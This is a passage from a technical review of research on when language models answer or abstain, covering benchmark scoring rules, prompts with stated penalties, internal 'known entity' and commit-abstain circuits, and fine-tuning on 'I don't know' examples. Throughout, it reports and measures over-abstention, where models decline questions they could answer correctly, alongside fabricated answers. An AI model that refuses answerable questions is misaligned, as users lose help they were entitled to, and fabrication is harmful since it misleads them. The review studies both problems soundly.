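The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, replies that don't help the user get 3 or 4, and fair replies with problems such as hallucinations get 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could still score below a fabricated answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure fabrication, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a perfect calibration error of zero.

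The sample is small, with ten benchmarks that the researchers chose for their influence. It also predates by a few months AA-Omniscience, which does penalize errors.

### Open rubrics

A separate test that penalizes errors has little influence if the most widely watched tests still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question of the existing tests, which they call an open rubric. For a confidence threshold of 75%, the prompt can set a 3-point penalty for an error or give an abstention three-quarters of the credit for a correct answer. Both versions reward the same behaviour. If errors carry no penalty, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess. Their 2025 preprint had proposed the same idea under the name "explicit confidence targets" and suggested adding it to SWE-bench and other tests.

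An open rubric makes a cautious model's accuracy comparable with a bold one's, because both know when guessing is free. The paper demonstrates this on SimpleQA with two OpenAI models:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rubric | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rubric | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
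| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a rubric, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When a rubric makes it clear that both models should guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher.

In the GPT-5-mini rows, the model's default caution removed 55.9 of the 76.7 errors it made when guessing (73%), but also 5.8 of the 21.8 correct answers (27%). Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 63% of each. Withholding only wrong answers would have removed 80% of the errors and no correct answers.

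Only about 9% of the withheld answers would have been right, so an error penalty of a little over a tenth of a point is enough to justify withholding them. These figures don't show how much warranted assertion GPT-5-mini gave up, because they are totals from separate runs and mix guesses with well-grounded answers. If the model's confidence was about 9% on every withheld answer, none of the lost correct answers was warranted. But suppose that, for every 100 questions in the test, it withheld three answers in which it had 90% confidence and about 59 in which it had 5%. The totals would be the same, and nearly half of the correct answers it lost would have had good grounds.

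### The cost of a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues' main experiment was the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The paper reports accuracy and net score for four models. The share of wrong answers is the difference between accuracy and net score.

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Errors removed per correct answer lost |
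|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about 3 |

(The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is rough, because its three lost points could be anything from two to four before rounding.)

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four based on net score, which rises from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5, for instance. The check improves the net score at any error penalty above about 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and about 0.2 for GPT-5. Grok 4 and GPT-5 started with the same accuracy, and the check removed nearly the same number of errors from each, but it removed almost twice as many correct answers from Grok 4. The same method can therefore suppress much more warranted assertion in one model than in another, although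 these totals also include lucky guesses.

The researchers then repeated the test with open rubrics and report that the check helped at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they had the model pick the better answer when its two answers disagreed, instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. They argue that a developer can adapt a method in this way only if the scoring rule is known. The result at zero therefore doesn't show that abstaining on inconsistent answers no longer withholds correct ones.

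The open rubric also showed how much each model withheld by default. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46% without any check. For the other three models, the same instruction changed accuracy by at most one point.

### Do models adjust to a stated penalty?

In Kalai and colleagues' test, models partly responded to open rubrics. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

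Other studies found that raising the stated penalty for a wrong answer barely changed how often models abstained. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, questions from Humanity's Last Exam and two other tests of reasoning. The penalty ranged from 0 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0% to 99%, yet the models answered almost every question. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made no noticeable difference. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 frontier models also almost never abstained on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, at penalties from 1 to 100.

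Wang and colleagues also asked each model for its confidence and applied the correct threshold themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more, so the stated confidence contained information the models weren't using when deciding whether to answer. The gains were large. GPT-5-nano, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence on that exam was off by at least 47 percentage points on average, so some wrong answers cleared even a strict threshold.

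It isn't clear why Kalai and colleagues' models responded and these did not. Kalai and colleagues' prompts stated the threshold directly, so the models didn't have to work it out from the penalty, but a smaller test of theirs that stated penalties gave similar results. The type of question may matter more. Kalai and colleagues used questions of pure recall, while all the tests that found no response used exam problems, on which a model reasons its way to some answer.

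Asking recall questions doesn't guarantee that models will respond to the rubric, however. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave open rubrics to 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and asked 500 short factual questions. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The threshold itself had little effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. A sentence that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55% abstention. In eight other open models, some with up to 32 billion parameters, abstention changed by less than five points when the extra line was present.

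The extra line made the models withhold far too many answers. At a threshold of 50%, OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions, although it got about 32% of those right when told always to answer. Moon also tried an external threshold based on each model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct, recalibrated on the same questions. At 50%, this let through 46% of the answers on average, and 71% of them were correct. The extra line let through 7%, of which 82% were correct. The small models' estimates therefore provided usable grounds for giving many of the withheld answers, though the external threshold worked less well when Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and applied it to another.

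Moon concludes that a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model is following the stated rule. An instruction reported to make a model more honest may have raised its abstention rate only by naming abstention as an option.

### Prompts that combine payoffs with confidence

To find out whether a prompt makes a model withhold correct answers, one needs to know what the model would have said. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) first lets a model answer or abstain, then makes it give a best guess to each question it declined. This reveals the share of wrong answers that the model had withheld and the share of correct answers that it had given. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score that is zero for a model that answers everything, answers nothing or abstains at random. The score weighs the two shares equally, however harmful an error would be, and counts lucky guesses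 as correct.

The I-CALM prompt includes a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. It also includes a request for a confidence score and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set with many questions about obscure people and works.

| Method | Questions answered | Answers given that were wrong | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
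|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |

The simple instruction removed the most errors, but it also discarded more than half of the correct answers. Its effect was more extreme on Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM kept far more correct answers, but for GPT-5 mini, an external threshold on the stated confidence did slightly better at the same coverage. I-CALM outperformed the threshold on the other two models in the comparison, most clearly on Llama 3 8B, where it kept 81% of the correct answers, compared with the threshold's 64%.

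Much of the protection against over-abstention came from the request for a confidence score. Without that request, GPT-5 mini's coverage under I-CALM fell from 56% to 25%. Without the payoffs, coverage rose to 76%, and the share of answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%.

GPT-5 mini does not seem to have calculated from the payoffs. With 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%, yet only 64% of the answers it gave under I-CALM were right. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty to 100, which should push the threshold above 99%, the model still kept about 90% of its correct answers. When they gave 40 points for an abstention and 1 for a correct answer, abstaining always scored higher, but the model still kept 68% of its correct answers. It withheld more when the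 reward for abstaining was larger, and hardly reacted to the size of the penalty. Moon's small models hardly reacted even to the reward. In the open rubrics they received, the stated threshold was also the credit for abstaining, and raising it barely changed how often they abstained. The line that named "I abstain" as a possible reply did change how often they abstained.

A smaller test shows the same trade-off when the evidence is in the prompt. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) used 50 questions. Ten came with a passage containing the answer, and the other 40 had missing or conflicting evidence, so the model should have abstained. Without instructions, GPT-4o fabricated on 30% of the 50 questions and GPT-4o-mini on 38%. An instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient cut both figures to zero, but each model then also declined one of the ten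 answerable questions, which the paper reports as 10% over-abstention. One case in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%, and both models are old. The answerable questions should also have been easy, since GPT-4o-mini got all ten right without the instruction.

### When nobody states a penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a question, and that tests without a stated rubric are therefore closer to real use. They suggest that such tests could score each question according to how much harm an error would do, which would measure whether a model can estimate the stakes without being told. A made-up weight limit for a lift, for example, matters more than a made-up expansion of an acronym. They add that assigning these scores would be difficult.

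Their main reply is that open rubrics let a model tell an exam from ordinary use. Students guess on exams when wrong answers lose no marks, but they don't do the same in conversation. A model that meets only unstated binary grading can't learn the difference and is, in the paper's phrase, "always in exam mode". The 2025 preprint also allows the threshold to go in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's first question. A medical service could then set a high threshold and a quiz app a low one, without their users having to do anything. This would work only with models that follow the stated threshold, and the evidence that they do is weak.

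Even a model that followed every stated threshold would need a default policy for questions that don't state one. By default, GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and o4-mini left 3%, although their accuracy was nearly the same when they were told to guess. Users who state no penalty get the default policy, so an evaluation has to report results both with and without a rubric.

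## What inside a model decides between answering and abstaining

Researchers have started to trace the computations that determine how readily a model abstains by default. If the same computation allows both fabrications and well-grounded answers, weakening it will suppress both, but if separate computations allow them, a developer might be able to suppress fabrication alone.

### Reading and altering internal activity

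A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each word or word fragment. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the hidden state, such as whether the coming answer will be right. A feature is a pattern, or direction, in the hidden state that tends to appear with a particular concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into thousands of patterns, few of which are active at once.

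A successful probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. Researchers test whether that information affects the output by changing the hidden state partway through the computation, either steering the model by adding a large or small amount of a feature or replacing a value with one from a different prompt. Many studies don't include questions that the model answered correctly before the change, so they can't show how it affects warranted assertion.

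### The known-entity account

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or abstains. They prompted it for the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. It wrote "pickleball" when the prompt was a bare sentence to complete, but when the prompt was a question to a chat assistant, it wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

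In their account, the assistant declines by default. Features active in any user-assistant conversation switch on a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group. When a question mentions someone the model has learned about, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group. Meanwhile, other features promote the name of a sport, and the model answers "basketball".

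The model fabricates when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The signal that permits a warranted answer about Jordan therefore also seems to permit a fabrication about Karpathy, because it tracks whether the person is familiar, not whether the model has the particular fact.

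Other interventions mostly fit this account. Strengthening the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it replace the correct answer, "basketball", with words such as "Hypothetical". These tests used individual prompts, so they don't show how often correct answers are lost. The account is probably incomplete, because strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity.

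Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mainly on known entities of all four types, and another mainly on unknown ones, including names close to real ones, such as a film called "20 Angry Men".

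Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them, while removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player. For known entities, the main evidence is an example in which the steered model declined a question about a famous basketball player. They don't report how many questions the model stopped answering correctly because of the steering.

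There is reason to expect that the steering prevented many correct answers. To recall a fact, later parts of the model attend to the name and extract information associated with it. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these parts attend less to the name, even when the entity was known. The steering may therefore have interfered with recall as well as with the decision to answer.

The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this later training repurposed an existing familiarity signal to control refusals. If so, training a model to abstain may teach it to answer or abstain based on whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether its answer is well grounded.

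### Steering a feature does not show that the model uses it

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering of Gemma 2 2B on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. But this steering pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set the feature to a high value within its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

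In a test of the known-entity feature, the model was 11 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Copying the whole hidden state from the common-name question into the alias question recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. The information that helped recall must therefore have been elsewhere in the hidden state.

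Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown entities. Llama 3.1 8B abstained 45 points more often on questions about unknown entities than on matched questions about known ones. Copying the direction's value from an unknown-entity question into a known-entity question raised abstention by about 40 points, or 89% of this gap. Copying the value the other way removed only 7% of the gap. A value taken from an ordinary question was therefore enough to make Llama abstain on known entities, although its abstentions on unknown entities hardly depended on this direction. Gemma showed the opposite pattern: the first change reproduced 27% of its gap, and the second removed 61%. The study did not record whether the suppressed answers to these questions would have been correct.

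A smaller experiment was more selective. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could perfectly separate real from invented entities in Gemma 2 2B. But adding the direction that best separated them made the model fabricate more. Refusals depended on a different direction, nearly perpendicular to the detection directions the researchers tested. They steered the model with a combination of a detection direction and part of the refusal direction.

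| Questions | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% declined | 73% declined |
| 30 about plausible-sounding invented facts | 13% declined | 60% declined |
| 25 easy, about real things | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 20 obscure, about real things | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| 10 about real names that sound invented | 60% correct | 60% correct |

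The steered model declined 24 of the 44 questions about invented things that it had previously answered, and lost one of 51 correct answers. This is the clearest sign in these studies that an intervention can suppress fabrication while sparing warranted answers, though with a sample of 51, the true loss rate could be as high as about 10%. The result also covers only fabrication about invented things. Before steering, the model got four of the ten questions in the last row wrong. Afterwards it declined only one of the 55 real questions, so at least three wrong answers about real things remained. The larger Gemma 2 9B resisted the same steering.

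### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that drive the decision to answer or abstain, instead of starting from a concept such as familiarity. They studied ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from three datasets and included open questions with no definite answer and reading tasks that left out necessary information.

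For each question, the researchers compared the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. The sign of the difference matched the model's behaviour in about 98% of cases. They then attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between words, and to each block that processes words separately. They tuned the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to open every gate and then, from the same starting point, with pressure to close every gate. The circuit consisted of the parts whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the total. Parts that promoted answering tended to come earlier in the model than parts that promoted abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

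Strengthening either group moderately had these average effects:

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention parts strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Answering parts strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the parts of the model involved in abstention removed a third of the answers to unanswerable questions and 14% of the answers to answerable ones. This is better than withholding answers at random, but it still reduces one error by increasing the other, much as raising the threshold for answering would.

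Removing parts of the circuit suggests why. Without the abstention parts, models answered more borderline questions, but their scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost as well as before. Surprisingly, removing the answering parts also made the models answer more, and it badly damaged that separation. The abstention parts therefore seem to act mainly as a threshold, while the answering parts carry much of the information about which questions to answer. Suppressing the answering parts to prevent fabrication could badly damage a model's ability to tell answerable from unanswerable questions.

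A small classifier that read the circuit's activity without changing it cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32% to 13%. It also raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%, which implies that slightly fewer unanswerable questions were answered. The circuit's activity therefore contained the information needed to reduce both kinds of error, but simply strengthening parts of the circuit did not use it.

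None of these figures measures whether the answers were correct. Nguyen and colleagues labelled questions as answerable or not, and did not address wrong answers to answerable questions. Some of the answers lost when they strengthened the model's abstention parts may have been fabrications.

### Answerable questions can still get fabricated answers

The earlier question about Adam Kalai's birthday has an answer, but a model invented others. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separates this problem from that of questions with no answer. Wagner sorted five models' responses into correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and responses to unanswerable questions. He then compared two ways of telling these categories apart: classifiers that use the probabilities a model gave to the words of its answer, and probes of the model's hidden states. The table gives the range of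 AUROC across models of 2 to 14 billion parameters.

| Signal | Correct vs wrong answers | Answerable vs unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer's words | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence tracked correctness but was a poor indicator of whether a question had an answer. The hidden-state probe for answerability showed the reverse pattern, grouping wrong answers with correct ones even when Wagner left all the wrong answers out of its training. Hidden states also contain information about correctness, since a separate probe for it reached 0.80 or more in the three largest models. Wagner does not claim that information about answerability and information about correctness are strictly separate.

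An intervention on an answerability signal might therefore stop a model from answering impossible questions, with little loss of correct answers, but not stop it from inventing birthdays. Wagner didn't test this, because he read the hidden states without altering them.

Wagner tested an instruction to point out false assumptions. With it, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of questions that contained one, but also to 57% of sound questions. When a probe selected which questions received the instruction, the rates were 42% and 14%. Selecting the same number of questions at random gave 26% and 20%. Much of the instruction's effect was therefore to make the model object more often to all questions, though the probe helped somewhat to distinguish between the two kinds. He did not score whether the model's answers to the sound questions were correct.

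### Confident errors that look like knowledge

Some fabrications use the same recall process as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago. That link can help the model answer some questions about him correctly, but it can also lead the model to say wrongly that he was born there. When a model invents a birthplace for an obscure person, it has no such link to draw on.

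They sorted errors into these two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the person's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as association-driven. In Llama 3 8B, 16% of errors were association-driven, and these were more common for popular subjects. Probes separated the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC for association-driven errors was only 0.58 to 0.69. Association-driven errors resemble correct recall partly because the sorting method selects for that resemblance, but other measurements of the hidden states also showed it.

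Models can be confidently wrong even when they have the correct answer. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of fabrications in these cases came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. Many correct answers came with low certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that existing methods for reducing fabrication had limited effect on such high-certainty errors.

Evidence also suggests that hidden states contain more knowledge than the output reveals. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate on about 7% of questions even though the model had failed to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts. But abstention depends on deciding which of a model's answers to many questions are sound, which is a different task from ranking candidate answers to one question.

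Probes also tend to do worse on material unlike their training data. Wagner's answerability probe scored at least 0.97 on the dataset it was trained on, but a classifier that used only which words the questions contained reached 0.87. The same probe scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on real users' questions with false assumptions. A probe trained on those questions did only slightly better, so most of the drop reflects a harder task with fewer clues in the wording. Alves and Vermeersch's probe for correctness also did much worse on questions without a supporting passage. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) had already cited work by Levinstein and Herrmann suggesting that lie detectors based on hidden states were not yet fully reliable.

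The overlap between errors and knowledge also limits what training can do. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions where its errors were not driven by a strong association, and to keep answering those it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced this kind of error, 28% of those that had produced association-driven errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Because association-driven errors look like knowledge, the training was no more likely to suppress them than to suppress correct answers.

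## Fine-tuning models on "I don't know" examples

When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions, they followed a recipe that several research groups had developed in 2023 and 2024. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on prompts paired with the desired replies, called targets. In its basic form, the recipe has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set, once or several times.
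2. Compare its answers with the reference answer, and label the question unknown if the model usually gets it wrong.
3. Make "I don't know" the target for unknown questions, and a correct answer the target for known ones.
4. Fine-tune the model on both groups together.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to give the correct answer to every question, even if it has never learned the fact. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches the model to guess, because it is never shown an answer like "I don't know". Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, found some support for this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 13B in the ordinary way on 8,000 trivia questions, and it was unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of them. Its accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 familiar questions then fell from 100% to 88%.

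### R-Tuning

R-Tuning asks the model each training question only once. In its main version, the target is always the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had not. A variant replaces the answers to questions the model got wrong with phrases such as "It is not known".

Zhang, Diao and colleagues scored the main version by average precision. They ranked a model's answers by confidence, measured accuracy above each cut-off and averaged the results, so the score reflects both how much the model knows and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU subjects included in training, LLaMA 13B scored 69 with R-Tuning and 52 with ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were less consistent on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. On subject areas left out of training, R-Tuning raised the 13B model's score from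 64 to 77 but lowered the 7B model's from 78 to 75.

The variant that replaces answers gives a more direct view of the trade. The paper reports how many questions each trained model answered, and how accurate the original model had been on those questions and overall. For LLaMA 13B on ParaRel, these figures imply the following:

| Subject areas | Declined, of questions the original model got wrong | Declined, of questions it got right |
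|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 84% | 17% |
| Left out of training | 86% | 40% |

On new subjects, the model suppressed errors about as well as before, but it declined more than twice as large a share of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since the original model answered each question only once.

### Training on ten answers per question

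In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test of knowledge. They had Llama 2 Chat 7B answer each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, ten times, and labelled a question known only if all ten answers were correct. They called the resulting training set an "Idk dataset". By this standard, the model knew 45% of the test questions.

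After fine-tuning, the model declined 84% of the unknown questions and gave wrong answers to only 6% of all questions. But it also declined 43% of the known questions. It had answered each of these correctly ten times in a row, so few of those answers could have been lucky guesses, and they were warranted by almost any standard.

Training on labels made for another model increased over-abstention. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on labels made for Mistral 7B, it declined to answer 61% of the questions it knew. With labels made for Baichuan 2 7B, it declined 81%. Part of the increase was because those datasets contained more "I don't know" targets.

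A second stage of training recovered some of the lost answers. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of the dataset, then trained it on pairs of replies from the other half. The pairs trained it to prefer the correct answer over "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer for unknown ones. Compared with fine-tuning alone, correct answers rose from 29% to 39% of all questions, but appropriate abstentions fell from 46% to 39%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries not used in the training, the second stage reduced appropriate abstentions by more than it increased correct answers.

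### Prudence and over-conservativeness

Yang and colleagues measured the two sides of the trade separately by comparing each model's replies before and after training. Their prudence score covers questions that the original model did not answer correctly:

prudence = abstentions / (abstentions + wrong answers)

It leaves out any of these questions that the trained model now gets right. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the trained model declines, out of those the original model answered correctly. A model that answers everything scores 0% on both, and one that declines everything scores 100%.

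They tested three ways of building the training set, each using ten sampled answers per question. "Absolute" labels a question known if at least one of the ten answers is right. "Confidence" uses the same labels but puts a statement of confidence before each known answer. "Multisample" includes all ten answers as separate examples and replaces only the wrong ones with "I don't know". A question the model gets right nine times out of ten therefore appears nine times with an answer and once with a refusal.

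The table gives results for Llama 2 Chat 13B on TriviaQA. For "Confidence", it shows the version that expresses confidence in words.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt permitting "I don't know", no training | 34% | 12.5% |
| Absolute | 48% | 10% |
| Confidence, in words | 59% | 11% |
| Multisample | 68% | 16% |

Absolute and Confidence did better than the prompt on both prudence and over-conservativeness, so these methods did more than raise the threshold for answering. Multisample had the highest prudence but was also more over-conservative. On a different set of questions, Multisample's over-conservativeness rose to 24% and its prudence fell slightly, to 65%. Absolute's over-conservativeness stayed at 10%, but its prudence fell to 31%. On new questions, a fine-tuned model can therefore abstain too often or fabricate more, depending on how its training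 set was built.

### Why refusals spread to known questions

One proposed cause is that similar questions get opposite targets. Suppose a model is asked for the birthplaces of two equally obscure footballers and happens to get one right. The recipe trains it to answer that question and decline the other, although its hidden states for the two may be almost the same. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this static conflict in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They found many "I don't know" examples whose hidden states closely matched those of examples with an answer as the target.

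*GRAIT*, a later paper by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), estimated how each "I don't know" example would change the model's behaviour on other questions by comparing gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's parameters during training. Examples that pushed the model more strongly to decline unknown questions also tended to push it more strongly to decline known ones, with a correlation of 0.89. The paper concludes that training can reduce over-abstention but not eliminate it.

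A hard cutoff between known and unknown also discards degrees of confidence. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right. Cheng and colleagues' rule would therefore label that question unknown 40% of the time. Yang and colleagues' rule is too lenient. A question that the model gets right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten, so it would usually count as known. Under "Absolute", the model would then learn to answer without hedging a question it usually gets wrong.

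R-Tuning labels each question from a single attempt, so its labels also depend on luck. Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested an alternative that samples ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions with the most disagreement as unsure, without checking which answers are right. Average precision rose in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on MMLU. Agreement may be a better guide than a single answer to whether the model has grounds for an answer, but marking half of the questions as unsure is arbitrary.

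The third cause is that the model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning while the training labels stay fixed, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues call dynamic conflict. To measure it, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it again on the rest. On MMLU, its correctness score rose on 69% of the questions on which it had scored below 0.5. On TriviaQA, it rose on between 12% and 23% of such questions, depending on how many examples they used. The MMLU figure probably overstates the problem, because the score was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so even a tiny rise counted as an improvement. On TriviaQA, the score rose only if at least one more of the model's ten answers to a question was right.

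The R-Tuning results suggest that such shifts can be large. Ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA 13B's accuracy on ParaRel from 42% to 67% in the subject areas covered in training. Labels based on the original model would therefore have marked as unknown many questions that it could have answered after training, whether by learning new facts or by making better use of facts it had already stored.

### CRaFT and GRAIT

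CRaFT, a method proposed by Zhu, Ma and colleagues, tries to remove both kinds of conflict from the training set. It first runs the trial fine-tuning just described and discards low-scoring questions on which the model did not get worse. From the remaining questions, it uses the known ones with the most certain answers and the unknown ones with the least certain answers. This selection tends to leave out confident errors, so CRaFT does little to teach a model to withhold them.

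The researchers judged CRaFT by a measure they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score. It can be written as

correct answers − wrong answers × (original correct / original wrong)

The original model scores zero, and a model that withholds answers at random also scores zero on average. The score implicitly penalizes errors by an amount that depends on how accurate the model was before training. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, each error subtracts two points, so answering is worthwhile only above 67% confidence. The same model is less accurate on Natural Questions, where each error subtracts only 0.7 points.

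CRaFT outscored the basic recipe in all eight combinations of model and question set. But in seven of them it produced fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones, and in the eighth it produced more of both. On this evidence, CRaFT usually increased over-abstention, which it was designed to reduce.

GRAIT, the 2025 successor, uses the gradients to choose "I don't know" examples that teach abstention efficiently. It then gives more weight to the examples that affect unknown questions more than known ones. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues compared it with both earlier methods, using the same number of training examples for each. The table shows the percentages of questions answered correctly and incorrectly.

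| Method | Llama 2 7B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.6 / 52.8 | 66.8 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 |
| Basic recipe | 44.5 / 39.6 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 56.6 / 28.3 |
| CRaFT | 43.9 / 36.4 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 57.8 / 27.7 |
| GRAIT | 43.5 / 27.1 | 50.4 / 6.9 | 55.3 / 18.3 |

On MMLU, GRAIT removed almost half of Llama 2's errors while correct answers fell by only two percentage points. This is a strong result, though the model may have declined more questions it knew than the net fall suggests, because it may also have learned to answer others. With Llama 3, GRAIT removed a similar number of errors, but correct answers fell by 16 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the basic recipe, CRaFT and GRAIT would have nearly the same net score for Llama 3 on MMLU, between 42 and 44. With a penalty of 2, CRaFT and GRAIT would score well above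 the basic recipe.

The weighting step, which was meant to prevent over-abstention, raised correct answers by at most 1.7 points in any of the eight comparisons. The choice of known examples mattered much more. Llama 3 got the 50.4% correct and 6.9% wrong shown above when the known examples were only the best-known questions. With randomly chosen known questions, it got 61.4% correct and 20.5% wrong, and with the least well known, 64.0% correct and 25.3% wrong. Choosing less well-known examples therefore worked much like lowering the threshold for answering.

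### How well the results hold up

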